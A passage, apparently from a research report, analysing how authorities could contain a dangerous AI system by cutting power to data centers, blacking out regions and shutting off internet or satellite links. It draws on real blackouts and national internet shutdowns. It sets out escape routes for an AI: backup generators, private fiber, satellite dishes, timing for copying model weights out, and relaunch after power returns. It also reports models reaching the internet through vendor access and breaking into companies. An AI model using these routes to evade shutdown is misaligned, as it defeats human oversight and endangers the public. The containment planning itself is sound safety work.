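Scaling from the 2024 event gives a rise of 0.20 Hz (6,434 × 0.047 ÷ 1,500), and scaling from the 2026 event gives 0.16 Hz (6,434 × 0.092 ÷ 3,800). The frequency would therefore peak at around 60.16 to 60.20 Hz. The higher figure may be closer, because Dominion logged the second loss in July 2026 more than a minute after the first, and PJM's frequency may have peaked before it. If the first 2,970 MW alone caused the peak, the 2026 event also gives 0.20 Hz.

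This calculation assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the loss, that the frequency starts at exactly 60 Hz and that no power station or other customer disconnects in response. It also assumes a similar mix of power stations. On a mild spring night, fewer large generators are turning, so the frequency would rise faster. Some would already be at their lowest sustainable output and, as Power Magazine points out, could not reduce it further when the load fell.

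A peak of 60.2 Hz would be unusual but probably not dangerous in itself. PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) would require data centers to operate normally up to 61.2 Hz. By the same rough arithmetic, PJM would have to lose 38 to 50 GW of demand to reach that level, and its large computing sites draw only about 10 GW today. PJM also gets help from its neighbors, because it is part of a connected grid that covers most of the United States and Canada east of the Rocky Mountains. Texas and Ireland have much smaller grids, so the same loss would raise the frequency more there.

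Disconnecting the sites in steps would reduce the effect. The table assumes ten minutes between steps, because PJM needed nine to recover its balance in July:

| Method | Largest single loss | Estimated peak frequency | Time from first cut to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clusters at once | 6,434 MW | 60.16 to 60.20 Hz | None |
| Loudoun, then Prince William | 4,248 MW | 60.10 to 60.13 Hz | 10 minutes |
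| Five equal steps | 1,287 MW | 60.03 to 60.04 Hz | 40 minutes |

Each of the five steps would be smaller than the losses of 2024 and 2025, which the grid handled with no advance warning. Because the disconnection would be planned, PJM could also tell power stations to reduce their output just before each step.

The load has to come back in steps too. NERC warns that reconnecting a lot of load too quickly makes it hard to balance supply and demand and control the voltage. If all 6,434 MW returned in one minute, the frequency would drop by about as much as it had risen. Low frequency is usually the more urgent problem because power stations may have no spare output. After a long shutdown, some stations would have stopped completely, and a large steam plant can take many hours to restart.

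### Why voltage may be the tighter limit

Generators across half a continent would share the change in frequency, but most of the change in voltage would occur at a few substations in two Virginia counties. In 2024, the loss of 1,500 MW raised the voltage there by 7%. The rise in the larger case can't be calculated by multiplying that by four, because it depends on which lines are in service, how many capacitors are on and which nearby power stations are running. But the margin is small, because under PJM's draft a data center may disconnect if the voltage stays more than 10% above normal for longer than a second, or immediately at 20%.

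When data centers leave the grid, the voltage rises for those that remain, which can cause some of them to leave as well, as 1,099 MW of load apparently did in July. An order to disconnect half of a cluster could therefore end with most of it on backup power. High voltage can also damage equipment, including equipment in homes and businesses on the same lines.

Operators have several ways to prevent this. In July, automatic protection switched off some capacitor banks, and staff took further steps by hand over about four minutes. Power stations also adjusted their generators to lower the voltage, and those close to the clusters helped most. With warning, Dominion could switch off capacitors and turn on reactors in time with each step of a shutdown. It couldn't do all of this in advance, because the voltage would be too low while the data centers were still drawing power. This is a strong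 reason to disconnect a region in steps, even if the frequency would allow a single cut.

### Existing ways to move data centers off the grid

Grid operators already have procedures for taking data centers off the grid during power shortages. One operator, PJM, can declare an emergency use of backup generators. It first warns large customers that they may have to be ready to switch to their own generators within 15 minutes. PJM issued such a warning on the evening of July 2, 2026, during a heat wave, when power lines and generators were short of capacity around Baltimore, Washington and northern Virginia. It never had to take the next step, according to ReliabilityFirst, which oversees grid reliability in the area.

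Switching data centers to backup generators needs legal authorization because air pollution permits usually limit how long diesel generators may run. *July Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Energy Department issued an emergency order for PJM that covered both power station emissions and the use of backup generators at large loads. The department had issued similar orders during a winter storm in January, including one for Texas. It issued these orders under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act.

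Texas went further with Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025. It applies to customers with a demand of at least 75 MW. Only those that connect to the grid after December 31, 2025, must have equipment that allows their load to be cut when the state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), orders emergency blackouts. This requirement is probably the closest thing in US law to a remote switch for data centers. In a shortage, ERCOT can also tell large sites with backup generators to run them or else use less power.

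All of these measures are meant to free up electricity for other customers, so they succeed even if a data center keeps computing on its own generators. Even the Texas equipment cuts only the grid supply.

An emergency shutdown plan could still make use of the data centers' backup power. The grid operator would first ask every site in the region to switch to backup power in steps, with time to correct the voltage after each one. Once all the sites were running on their own generators, their electricians could cut the backup power everywhere at the same moment. This wouldn't disturb the grid, which would no longer be supplying the sites, and an AI agent would have little warning that its other copies were going down. However, the plan needs a cooperative electrician at every site, and a site with backup power for only part of its load would lose some machines at the first stage.

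Cutting power to a whole region would also shut down far more than the AI system being targeted. According to Dominion's slides, the two Virginia clusters handle 70% of the world's internet traffic. Even if that figure is much too high, most of the computers there probably have nothing to do with any one AI system.

Regulators are also wary of letting a grid operator single out large computing sites. In October 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected most of a PJM plan that included cutting power to large loads lacking matching new generation. It found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The plan concerned the supply of electricity, which is PJM's job, so an order based on what the computers were doing would be harder to defend.

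### How ride-through standards would change the picture

David Souder, who runs system operations at PJM, called the repeated transfers "unsustainable" in September (PJM, 2026). On November 16, PJM asked FERC to approve ride-through requirements for computing sites of 50 MW or more, which would oblige their equipment to stay connected during brief disturbances. The requirements would take effect on January 16, 2027, and existing sites would have at least a year to comply (PJM, 2026).

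Under PJM's September draft, a site would have to stay connected for at least a quarter of a second if the voltage fell below half its normal level. The dips of 2024 lasted less than a third of that. Once the voltage recovered, the site would have two seconds to return to at least 90% of its earlier consumption. A site could no longer switch to backup power just because a counter had recorded a certain number of dips. Equipment that can't work without a counter would have to tolerate at least six dips in 90 seconds, which is enough for the sequences of both 2024 and 2026.

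Texas approved its own requirements in July 2026, but they exempt many older sites (Egan and Choi, 2026, *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements*). Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* reports that a draft NERC paper recommends the Texas rules as a starting point for the rest of the country. NERC's May 2026 alert, *Essential Action to Industry*, called for "Essential Actions" on the risks from computing loads. In November, NERC sent FERC its first proposed standards for these loads (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). They mainly cover connection requirements and technical data, and NERC expects to add minimum ride-through requirements in 2027.

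These rules should make accidental transfers like the one in July rarer and smaller. They should also make deliberate disconnections easier to control, because sites meant to stay on would be less likely to disconnect when their neighbors do. Until existing sites comply, which may take until 2028 in PJM's area, anyone planning a regional cut has to assume that it will spread to other sites.

The rules apply to disturbances that last from a fraction of a second to a few minutes, so they would not make it easier to stop the computers. PJM also plans to start work in early 2027 on limits to how fast large sites may increase their load, which would help when the sites restart after a shutdown.

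NERC's draft rules could also help a shutdown by requiring the owners and operators of large computing sites, including those that train or run AI, to register with NERC. The threshold is 50 MW for sites connected at 100 kilovolts or more, according to Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. Officials with access to the register would know which company to call about each large site. But a 49 MW site could stay off the register and still run hundreds of copies of a finished model.

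## Blacking out a whole region and restoring the grid

A large data center usually has its own substation, so a utility can disconnect it without cutting power to its neighbors. A smaller one may share a line with homes, shops and a clinic. If responders know only that a dangerous system is somewhere in a city, they can be sure of cutting its grid power only by blacking out the whole city.

Blacking out a whole region doesn't require a list of AI computing sites, but every building with backup power keeps running. When Spain and Portugal accidentally lost all grid power on April 28, 2025, their data centers switched to backup power and kept working, according to *SPARC* (2026), a study of how power failures spread to the internet.

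### Cutting power one circuit at a time

Grid operators already black out neighborhoods on purpose when electricity runs short, a practice called load shedding. High-voltage lines carry power to local substations, and each substation feeds several circuits, which often serve a few thousand homes each. The grid operator tells the local distribution companies how many megawatts to drop. The companies open the breakers on enough circuits to do so, try to spare those that feed hospitals, and switch the cut to other circuits after an hour or more.

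Britain has separate procedures for planned power cuts during a long shortage and for sudden shortfalls. In a sudden shortfall, distribution companies act on instructions from the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the British grid (UK government guidance, 2026).

Cutting power to a circuit turns off everything on it, which limits how precisely an operator can choose what to shut down. When Texas shed about 20,000 MW of load in February 2021, some utilities could hardly rotate the outages between circuits, because so many of their remaining circuits fed hospitals or other sites they had to protect.

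Load shedding can also be automatic. If power stations fail and the frequency drops, relays open preselected circuits within a fraction of a second. Spain's grid, which normally runs at 50 Hz, sheds load in six steps, the last at 48 Hz.

During load shedding, the power stations keep running and the grid stays live up to the open breaker, so closing the breaker restores customers' power within seconds. In a collapse, the power stations stop too, and most of them need electricity from outside to restart.

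Anyone planning a deliberate blackout would want to shed load on every circuit in the region while the high-voltage lines stay live and power stations reduce their output or send it elsewhere. This looks feasible in steps for a single city on a large grid, but it would be dangerous for a region the size of Spain, because lines that carry little power push the voltage up. The Spanish government's 2025 inquiry concluded that automatic load shedding may have contributed to the excess voltage during that year's blackout. A badly managed cut could bring down the region's high-voltage grid and parts of neighboring grids.

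### The collapses of 2003 and 2025

On August 14, 2003, eight US states and Ontario lost 61,800 MW of load, and about 50 million people lost power. These figures come from *August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2004), the final report of the joint US-Canadian inquiry. That afternoon, overloaded lines in Ohio sagged into trees one after another, while a software fault kept the local utility from noticing. Each failure pushed more current onto the remaining lines. After a key line failed at about 4:06 p.m., the rest of the collapse took around seven minutes.

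*Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada*, the 2003 interim report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, put the longest US outages at two days, but later accounts put them at four. Parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Several of the province's nuclear reactors had shut down and took days to return to service.

The Iberian collapse was faster and had a different cause. Spanish and French operators had just calmed two episodes of unstable power flow, but the measures they used also raised the voltage. Many Spanish solar and wind plants helped hold the voltage down, but only in proportion to the power they were producing. When some of them reduced their output or disconnected, the voltage rose, and protective equipment disconnected more plants.

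The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, puts the first large loss of generation, 355 MW near Granada, at 12:32:57. The whole Iberian Peninsula was dark by 12:33:30. Automatic load shedding worked as designed but could not stop a collapse driven by high voltage. The frequency fell past Spain's last two load-shedding thresholds less than a quarter of a second apart.

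According to Bialek (2026), 55 million people lost power. Digital Substation, an industry publication, reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW of load and Portugal lost 5,900 MW.

| | United States and Canada, 2003 | Spain and Portugal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Load lost | 61,800 MW | 31,538 MW |
| Final collapse | About 7 minutes | Under 90 seconds |
| Partial restoration | All of New York City after about 29 hours | Half of Spain's demand after 10 to 11 hours |
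| Full restoration | Up to 4 days in the US, longer in Ontario | Portugal's grid after 12 hours, Spain's last customers after 26 |

Published durations for the blackout in Spain differ because some measure the time until the high-voltage grid was live and others the time until customers had power, which can come later. The high-voltage grid was fully live after about 15.5 hours. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that 99.95% of demand had been restored after 18.5 hours.

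### How operators restart a dead grid

Staff first open breakers across the dead network, so that power will go only where they send it. Most large power stations can't start without outside electricity, because their pumps, fans and controls run on it. A black start therefore begins with stations that can, typically hydroelectric plants, where a battery or small diesel engine is enough to open the gates and let water turn the turbine.

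A neighboring grid that still has power can do the same job, often sooner. French power reached a substation in the Basque Country 11 minutes after the Spanish blackout, and Moroccan power arrived in the south 20 minutes later. Electricity returned at 13:07 to the first Spanish customers, who used 31 MW around the border town of Irun.

Several hydroelectric plants that were legally required to start without outside power, known as a black start, could not run stably, the Spanish inquiry found. They joined the grid only when power arrived from elsewhere. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* lists failed restoration attempts in six areas, including Galicia and Andalucía. ENTSO-E's experts want realistic black start tests at least every three years. If officials blacked out a region on purpose and the grid around it stayed up, the region would be easier to restore because it could draw power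 from that grid.

Operators extend power from the first source along the lines toward larger power stations. This creates an island, a small working grid not connected to any others. A high-voltage line carrying no load raises the voltage, so energizing too much line too early can trip protective equipment and black out the island again. Spain's southern island had to start over after the link to Morocco cut out unexpectedly.

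Grid operators restore power to nuclear plants early in the sequence, because the fuel needs cooling even after a reactor shuts down. The four Spanish reactors at full power shut down automatically, according to CSN (2026), the country's nuclear regulator. If the outside supply fails, emergency diesel generators power a plant's safety equipment. All the Spanish plants had outside power again by 14:46, a little over two hours after the collapse. The first large fuel-burning unit joined the grid about half an hour later.

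Next, operators connect customers in blocks. Each block slows the island's generators, and too large a block can stall them. A common rule limits a block to about 5% of the generating capacity already running. Returning load also surges. Refrigerators, heaters and air conditioners normally run at different times, but after hours without power they all switch on together, so a neighborhood may draw twice its usual load at first. For an island with 1,000 MW of generation, the largest safe block is then:

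1,000 MW × 0.05 ÷ 2 = 25 MW of normal demand

By the same rule, operators would need 2,000 MW of generation running before they could reconnect a 100 MW data center in one step, even without a surge. Rooftop solar panels complicate the calculation because they can start feeding power into a fragile island without operators calling for it.

Finally, operators join the islands. Before closing the breaker between two islands, they have to match the voltage, frequency and timing of the current on both sides. A poor match can damage generators or shut down both islands. Spain joined its first two islands at 17:49 and its Catalan and Basque islands at 19:53. Load then came back much faster, because a bigger grid can take bigger blocks of load.

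| Time | Hours since the collapse | Spanish demand restored |
|---|---|---|
| 16:30 | 4 | 8% |
| 19:30 | 7 | 22% |
| 20:30 | 8 | 35% |
| 22:30 | 10 | 48% |
| 00:00 | 11.5 | 61% |
| 05:00 | 16.5 | 92% |
| 07:00 | 18.5 | 99.95% |

The percentages come from the Spanish inquiry and compare the restored load with the demand that operators had forecast for that hour.

### Batteries and telephones

During a blackout, substations depend on batteries to open and close breakers and to report their state to the control room. Those batteries commonly last several hours. Once they run out, someone has to drive to the substation, and the control room needs a working telephone or radio to tell that person what to do.

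On the first day of Spain's blackout, distribution companies couldn't operate some substations remotely, even after those substations had power again, and had to send crews. Control rooms had trouble reaching those crews, and in at least one case the national operator had trouble reaching a distribution company. Power Magazine reports that voice systems failed at distribution companies and power stations, while those of the national operators kept working. ENTSO-E's experts recommend at least 24 hours of communications that don't rely on public telephone networks.

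Accidental blackouts are short partly because operators start fixing them immediately, while the batteries needed to restore power are still charged. In a deliberate blackout, operators would wait, and those batteries would run down. The safest way to avoid this is to keep the high-voltage lines live and cut only the customers' circuits. If that's impossible, portable generators would have to be at substations before the cut begins.

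### Britain's five-day standard

Britain has set legal targets for restarting its grid, though it has never had to attempt this. NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Standard* requires the operator to have arrangements in place by December 31, 2026 to restore 60% of demand in each region within 24 hours and all of it within five days. NESO's *Assurance Framework 2026–27* applies the 24-hour target to seven regions separately.

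Spain reached 60% in less than half the time Britain allows. But the British standard uses peak national demand, while Spain's blackout came on a spring day when people needed little heating or cooling. Spain also had immediate help from France and Morocco. Ontario, which had a week of rolling blackouts, would probably have missed the British target. A planner who can't count on help from a strong neighboring grid should use the five-day figure and treat Spain's 26 hours as a good result.

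### What the data centers did

Within minutes of the blackout, traffic fell by 33 to 70% at four of Iberia's largest internet exchanges, the buildings where networks connect to one another. It then settled at the level of a normal night, according to Hohlfeld's *When the Lights Went Out*. People at home had lost power, but the routers and data centers that served them were still running.

Other measurements fit this account. Converge Digest reports that traffic at DE-CIX's Madrid exchange dropped from about 1,000 gigabits a second to 252, although the exchange's equipment stayed fully operational. Belson (2025), in *Sin Luz, Sin Internet*, found that Spanish traffic through Cloudflare, a large internet company, fell by 66% in the first half hour. But Aben and de Kock (2025), in *How RIS Saw the Iberian Power Outage*, found no significant change in the connections between networks that they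 monitor.

A fall in traffic is therefore poor evidence that computers have stopped. A model running in Madrid would have received fewer questions from local users that afternoon, but an agent there could have kept working against targets abroad.

Backup power failed at one major data center, where diesel generators began to break down hours into the blackout and parts of the building lost power. Hohlfeld found that this failure disturbed global internet routing more than the national blackout had. *SPARC* describes how, when an exchange site runs out of backup power, its members disconnect and their traffic moves to other sites. An AI developer with copies of a model in several cities could move its work in much the same way.

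The effects also reached people outside the blackout. Traffic on Orange's network in Morocco fell sharply 90 minutes after the Iberian grid failed and stopped completely about three hours later, according to the Internet Society. Orange said the power cuts had affected its international connections. Kentik (2025) confirmed that Starlink satellite internet customers in Spain stayed online through ground stations in other countries if they could power their dishes. An AI system with a generator and a dish could stay online the same way.

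There is less evidence about very large computers. Research centers protected their data and equipment with batteries and diesel generators, according to Chemistry World's *Research centres weather unprecedented blackout in Spain and Portugal*. *Los centros de investigación científica, sin incidencias por el apagón* (Oliveros and Dionis, 2025) reports that Spain's MareNostrum 5 supercomputer was working by May 1. It may have stopped between the blackout and that date. Operators of such machines often provide backup power for storage and networking but not for all the processors. The blackout didn't test any of the world's biggest AI training sites, because Iberia had none.

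### Would AI stop before hospitals and telephones?

Supporters of a regional blackout might hope that AI computing would stop before essential services did, because it uses so much power. That is probably true of a training run at a site with only partial backup, which would stop almost at once while hospitals continued on generators.

A regional blackout would not quickly stop a finished model in a well-equipped data center. In the Iberian blackout, mobile networks mostly worked for the first couple of hours, then began to fail as batteries at the masts ran out, according to Cloudflare TV's *Internet disruptions*. A data center's diesel usually lasts much longer than those batteries, so most people would lose phone service long before the model lost power.

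How long water lasts depends on the local system. Tanks on high ground can supply a town for hours without electricity, but pumps eventually have to refill them. In 2003 Cleveland's main pumping stations lost power, and parts of the city ran out of water on the first day. Hospitals last longer, but with reduced service. Hospitals in Madrid and Catalonia ran critical care on generators and suspended routine work, according to Power Technology. In a long blackout, hospitals and data centers would compete for the same diesel.

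A blackout works best against AI on ordinary computers in homes and offices, which rarely have generators. Desktops would stop immediately and laptops within hours. Finding every copy is also hardest on these computers, which is some reason to black out a whole region. But an AI that has spread to so many computers has probably spread beyond the region too.

### Twenty-four hours and ninety-six hours

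The table gives a rough timeline for a deliberate blackout, assuming that no data center receives more fuel and that AI sites draw their usual 60 to 80% of capacity.

| Hours after the cut | AI computing | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 | Machines without backup stop; the rest move to batteries and then generators | Lights, electric trains and traffic signals stop |
| 2 to 8 | A few generators fail | Mobile masts go silent; water pressure starts to fall |
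| 15 to 20 | Sites with a 12-hour reserve stop | Hospitals treat only urgent cases; substation batteries are low or flat |
| 30 to 40 | Sites with a 24-hour reserve stop | Some hospitals and water companies need more diesel |
| 60 to 80 | Sites with a 48-hour reserve stop | Most services depend on fuel deliveries |
| 120 to 160 | Sites with a 96-hour reserve stop | The same |

A site with a one-day fuel reserve would have enough to last through a 24-hour blackout. The blackout would halt training at sites with only partial backup power and shut down the least prepared sites, but most copies of a model in commercial data centers would keep running. If operators had kept the high-voltage lines live, they could restore power to most customers in steps within hours. If the grid had collapsed, recovery at Spain's pace would restore half of demand about 34 hours after the blackout began and nearly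 all of it by hour 43.

A 96-hour blackout would stop many more sites, but not those with four days of fuel, or operators who shut off most of the building and saved the diesel for a few racks. At Spain's pace, restoring the grid from a full collapse would take until about hour 115. If restoration took the five days that Britain allows, the last customers would get power back nine days after the blackout began. Nuclear plants in the region would also spend four days on emergency diesel generators unless grid operators kept a live line to each of them. Any plan should require them to do so.

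The extra days could help police search for the machines. During a blackout, a building running on generators is easy to notice, and a thermal camera on a helicopter could pick out its exhaust and cooling equipment. Hospitals, hotels and telephone exchanges would show up too, but police could check a few hundred buildings much faster than a few hundred thousand. Once they found the site, they could turn away fuel trucks and send electricians to disconnect the backup supply, and there would be little reason to keep the power off elsewhere.

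Operators also choose which circuits come back first, so they could leave known data centers until last. They have less control over computers that nobody has found. When power returns to a street, the machines there restart, and many launch their old programs automatically. If one of those programs is a copy of the dangerous system or the software that controls it, the blackout will only have paused the system, unless responders have used that time to cut the machines off from the network or prepare a way to detect them as they restart.

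## Cutting network connections, from one building to a whole country

Unplugging a data center's network cables leaves its computers running. A training run with its data on site could continue for weeks, and an agent with its own copy of a model could keep reasoning and writing programs. But the agent couldn't receive instructions, attack anyone outside the building or copy itself elsewhere. If it does all its harm over the internet, isolating it may be almost as good as stopping it. Isolation also preserves the contents of the machines' memory for investigators, whereas a power cut would erase them.

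After a building is isolated, programs the agent has already planted on victims' computers keep running, and the agent can still attack machines in the building that share a network with it.

### The ways out of a building

Fiber-optic cables usually enter a large data center at two or more points, so that one careless digger can't take the site offline. They end in what the industry calls a meet-me room, where technicians link the tenants' equipment to that of the carriers, the companies that move data between buildings. A tenant may have several other ways out:

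| Connection | Who can close it | Why responders might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers' internet lines | Carriers or building staff | A tenant may use several carriers |
| Internet exchange | Exchange operator or building staff | One cable may lead to hundreds of networks |
| Private links to a cloud company's other sites | The cloud company | The traffic never crosses the public internet |
| Cables between tenants | Colocation operator | The agent can leave through a neighbor's connection |
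| Management line, often a mobile modem | The tenant | Engineers deliberately keep it apart from the main network |
| Satellite dish | The tenant or the satellite company | It needs no cable out of the building |

A cloud company can turn off the network equipment in its own building within minutes. In a colocation data center, the operator can unplug one tenant and leave the others connected. If the cloud company or operator doesn't cooperate, authorities have to approach the carriers and exchanges one by one. Colgan and colleagues warn that missing a single path could defeat the effort.

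Private links are especially important at the largest AI companies. If responders cut a site's internet lines but leave its private fiber, a model can reach the internet through another of the company's sites. Cutting the private fiber would also stall a training run that the company had split among several sites.

The danger of a missed connection depends partly on its speed. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Dividing by the speed of the connection gives the time the model would need to copy itself out:

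| Missed connection | Speed | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Private fiber link | 100 gigabits a second | 80 seconds |
| Business internet line | 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
| Satellite dish, sending | 20 megabits a second | 4.6 days |
| Dial-up telephone line | 56 kilobits a second | 4.5 years |

A slow connection would delay the model's escape but wouldn't stop it from acting. Even the telephone line could carry about 7,000 characters a second, enough to send commands to machines elsewhere. An open connection has already caused harm during tests. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, Anthropic found three incidents since April 2026 in which its models got onto the internet through access that an outside vendor should not have given them, and then broke into three companies.

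Disconnecting a site also blocks the software commands that engineers elsewhere would use to stop the model. Someone inside the building then has to end the jobs or cut the power, because most software would keep running without a connection. But a system that fails closed, such as OpenAI's Control Room, would probably stop the model by itself once it could no longer check permissions.

### How a government takes a country offline

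The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Each has blocks of addresses, and its routers announce those blocks so that other networks can find a path to them. To take a country offline, a government normally orders the companies that run the country's networks to cut the connections.

The companies could unplug the equipment or turn it off, but *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, 2013) points out that this requires someone to be at the machines, which may be far apart. Route withdrawal is easier. An engineer changes a few lines in a router's settings, the network stops announcing its addresses, and within minutes routers elsewhere have no path to it.

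Route withdrawal mainly blocks incoming traffic, so computers on the network may still be able to send data out. Ordinary connections need replies and would fail, but a program could in principle keep resending a file without them until a machine abroad had received every piece. To contain an AI system, engineers would have to block outgoing traffic as well.

Filtering can cut a country's network connections at its gateways, where routers discard traffic while the route announcements stay up. It is more flexible than withdrawing the announcements because a router can discard everything or let chosen users through.

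In countries where most people go online by phone, a government may only need to call the mobile operators to cut off most of the public. Uganda's regulator told mobile operators to suspend public internet access from the evening of January 13, 2026, two days before a presidential election. Traffic at the country's main internet exchange fell from about 72 gigabits a second to 1, according to Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026). A mobile shutdown does little to a data center, however, because data centers communicate through fiber.

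### Egypt, 2011

The Egyptian government ordered a complete internet shutdown in January 2011, during protests against President Hosni Mubarak. The country had about 80 million people and 23 million internet users. The government also ordered mobile operators to suspend service in some areas. Vodafone said Egyptian law allowed such an order and the company had to comply, according to Corbin's *Internet, Telecom Networks Shut Down in Egypt*.

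The country was easy to disconnect. Its 51 networks depended on a few large companies for their links abroad, and most of its undersea cables led to one building, the Ramses Exchange, which was the main connection point of the state telecom company. Dainotti and colleagues reconstructed the shutdown from public records of route announcements. Cairo was two hours ahead of the times in this table:

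| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| January 27, 20:00 | Other networks can see 2,928 Egyptian address blocks |
| 20:24 | The first 15 disappear |
| 22:12 | After 236 losses, the main wave begins |
| About 22:32 | Roughly 2,500 blocks have disappeared in 20 minutes |
| 23:30 | 176 blocks remain |
| January 31, 20:46 | The Noor Group's 83 blocks disappear |
| February 2, 09:29 | The first blocks return |
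| 09:56 | More than 2,500 are back |

In *Egypt Leaves the Internet*, Cowie (2011), who worked for the routing-monitoring company Renesys, described the withdrawal of Egypt's routes as "virtually simultaneous" and counted about 3,500 lost routes. RIPE NCC's *Analysis of Egyptian Internet outage 27th January* tracked 3,089 address blocks. The totals differ because each counted a different set of routes, but both found that most of the country's routes disappeared within minutes late on the evening of 27 January. The routing records don't show who received the order first, because withdrawals take time to spread and routers' clocks differ.

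The four biggest providers went offline, but Noor kept all its routes for four days. Many observers suspected that the government had deliberately spared Noor because its customers included the stock exchange and two large banks. Cowie noted that the exchange had also arranged several separate internet connections as a precaution.

Other connections survived too. The few Egyptian routes that used IPv6, a newer version of internet addressing that was little used at the time, stayed up, which Dainotti and colleagues think was probably an oversight. Some of the state provider's address blocks also stayed reachable through foreign carriers, and at least three answered test messages on February 1. Egyptians found workarounds, such as using old modems to dial internet providers abroad over landlines that still worked. The cables that carry traffic between Europe and Asia through Egypt kept operating.

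The shutdown lasted almost five and a half days, and the protests continued throughout. Since nobody had damaged any equipment, most of the network came back in under half an hour.

Dainotti and colleagues also monitored a large block of unused internet addresses, which receives little except stray traffic, much of it from infected computers. The shutdown let them observe, by accident, how software behaves when it loses contact with its controller. Egyptian computers infected with Conficker, a worm that spreads without instructions, kept looking for other computers to infect wherever they could still send traffic out. Other infected computers belonged to a botnet, a group of machines that takes orders from a central controller. On January 31 the botnet began a coordinated scan of the internet from thousands of machines around the world, but its Egyptian members joined only after the country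 came back online.

An AI agent that depends on a model hosted elsewhere would stop working when it lost the connection, as the botnet did. An agent with its own model would be more like the worm and could keep running.

### Afghanistan and Iran

Afghanistan's shutdown in the fall of 2025 was the closest recent match to Egypt's. In mid-September the Taliban government began cutting fiber-optic service in individual provinces to "prevent immorality", eventually reaching as many as 15. It extended the ban to the whole country on September 29. *Nationwide Internet shutdown in Afghanistan extends localized disruptions* (Belson, 2025) reports that the number of announced blocks of 256 addresses fell from 604 to 197 in the first 20 minutes. By the end of the day only eight were left, some of them routed through companies in Pakistan and the United States. Traffic from Kabul disappeared about half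 an hour after traffic from other regions, probably because one mobile network went down more slowly.

Iran changed how it cut internet access over several shutdowns. In 2019 it withdrew the routes to about 440 address blocks and filtered the rest of the traffic. By June 2025, during a war with Israel, it could block traffic nationwide without withdrawing any routes. *Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout* (2025) traced the interference to a single point just beyond the country's gateways, while domestic websites and government services continued to work.

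In January 2026 Iran's government cut the country off again during mass protests. Belson (2026) found in *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* that traffic began to fall at 16:30 UTC on January 8, was down almost 90% half an hour later and reached practically zero around 18:45. This time domestic networks and telephone services failed as well, according to Filterwatch's *Total Blackout* (2026). A second shutdown began on February 28, within hours of the first US and Israeli airstrikes, and traffic fell to well under 1% of its previous level.

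| Shutdown | Main method | Usual routes still announced | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2011 | Route withdrawal | 6% | 5.5 days |
| Iran, June 2025 | Filtering | All or nearly all | About 7 days |
| Afghanistan, 2025 | Fiber and mobile service cut, routes withdrawn | About 1% | 47 hours |
| Iran, January 2026 | Filtering | About 98% | 17 to 19 days |
| Iran, February to May 2026 | Filtering with exceptions | About 97% | 87 days |

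The figures for Iran cover IPv4, the older addressing system, which carries nearly all of the country's traffic. The January figure is a range because service returned briefly on January 25 and more fully on January 27.

### What filtering has changed

Filtering lets a government keep some people online. *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (Madory, 2026) explains that Iran would have become completely unreachable, like Egypt, if it had withdrawn its IPv4 routes. Keeping them allowed it to give chosen users full access. In the second shutdown of 2026, officials and state media figures had "white SIM cards" with unfiltered access, and telecom companies sold similar "Pro Internet" cards to a limited group. *Iran's Internet Blackout* (Madory, 2026) reports far more traffic several weeks into the second shutdown than in the first ten days of the January shutdown.

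Responders to an AI incident could use such a list to keep hospitals, grid operators and investigators online. But an agent that had stolen a hospital's credentials might be able to use the hospital's access too. Permitted access also spread beyond its intended users in Iran, where the government cracked down on people who shared their connections, according to Madory's *Internet and Airstrikes*.

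Filtering at the border also misses services that don't depend on it. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) examined the networks that seemed to survive the second shutdown. About 98% of the observed paths to ArvanCloud, an Iranian company that stores and delivers web content, ran through its connections abroad. An Iranian video company had routed five of its 15 address blocks through a British content network, and those five stayed reachable. Border filtering would probably leave similar gaps for an AI company with machines in several countries.

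It is also hard to verify from outside that filtering has worked. Anyone watching only route announcements would have thought that Iran was online throughout its shutdowns. Scans of Iranian addresses showed about 3.6 times as many computers after each shutdown as before, because a device at the gateway was answering messages sent to unused addresses. Responders should therefore test whether they can exchange real data with known machines behind the cut, and ask victims whether the attacks have stopped.

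A government can restore service quickly if it wants to. *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026) reports that Sudan went offline ten times between April 13 and 23, 2026, for about three and a half hours each time, to prevent cheating in school exams. Iran also came back online abruptly, on May 26, but only partially. Traffic recovered that day to 40% of the year's earlier peak, with over 90% of web requests coming from Tehran (Cloudflare, 2026). It later rose as high as 90% of the pre-shutdown level before settling at around 59%. ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026) found in June that connections were still very slow and many restrictions remained.

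### Satellite links

*Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reports that no workaround that relied on ordinary internet connections could work during the shutdown. Iranians turned to short-range wireless links between devices and to illegal Starlink dishes. The government jammed Starlink in some cities, and a recent law treats its use as espionage, punishable by death. A United Nations body had also urged Norway, which shares responsibility for registering Starlink, to have the service disabled in Iran, but it continued to operate there.

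Jamming satellite signals is an old tactic. When Libya cut its internet in 2011, traffic through a foreign satellite provider collapsed at the same times, and Dainotti and colleagues suspect that the government jammed the signal.

Police would need to find an AI system's satellite dish to cut the link, but the satellite company could stop serving the dish without finding it. A government planning to isolate a site should therefore have contacts at satellite companies as well as carriers. This was difficult in Iran because the satellite company didn't want to cooperate.

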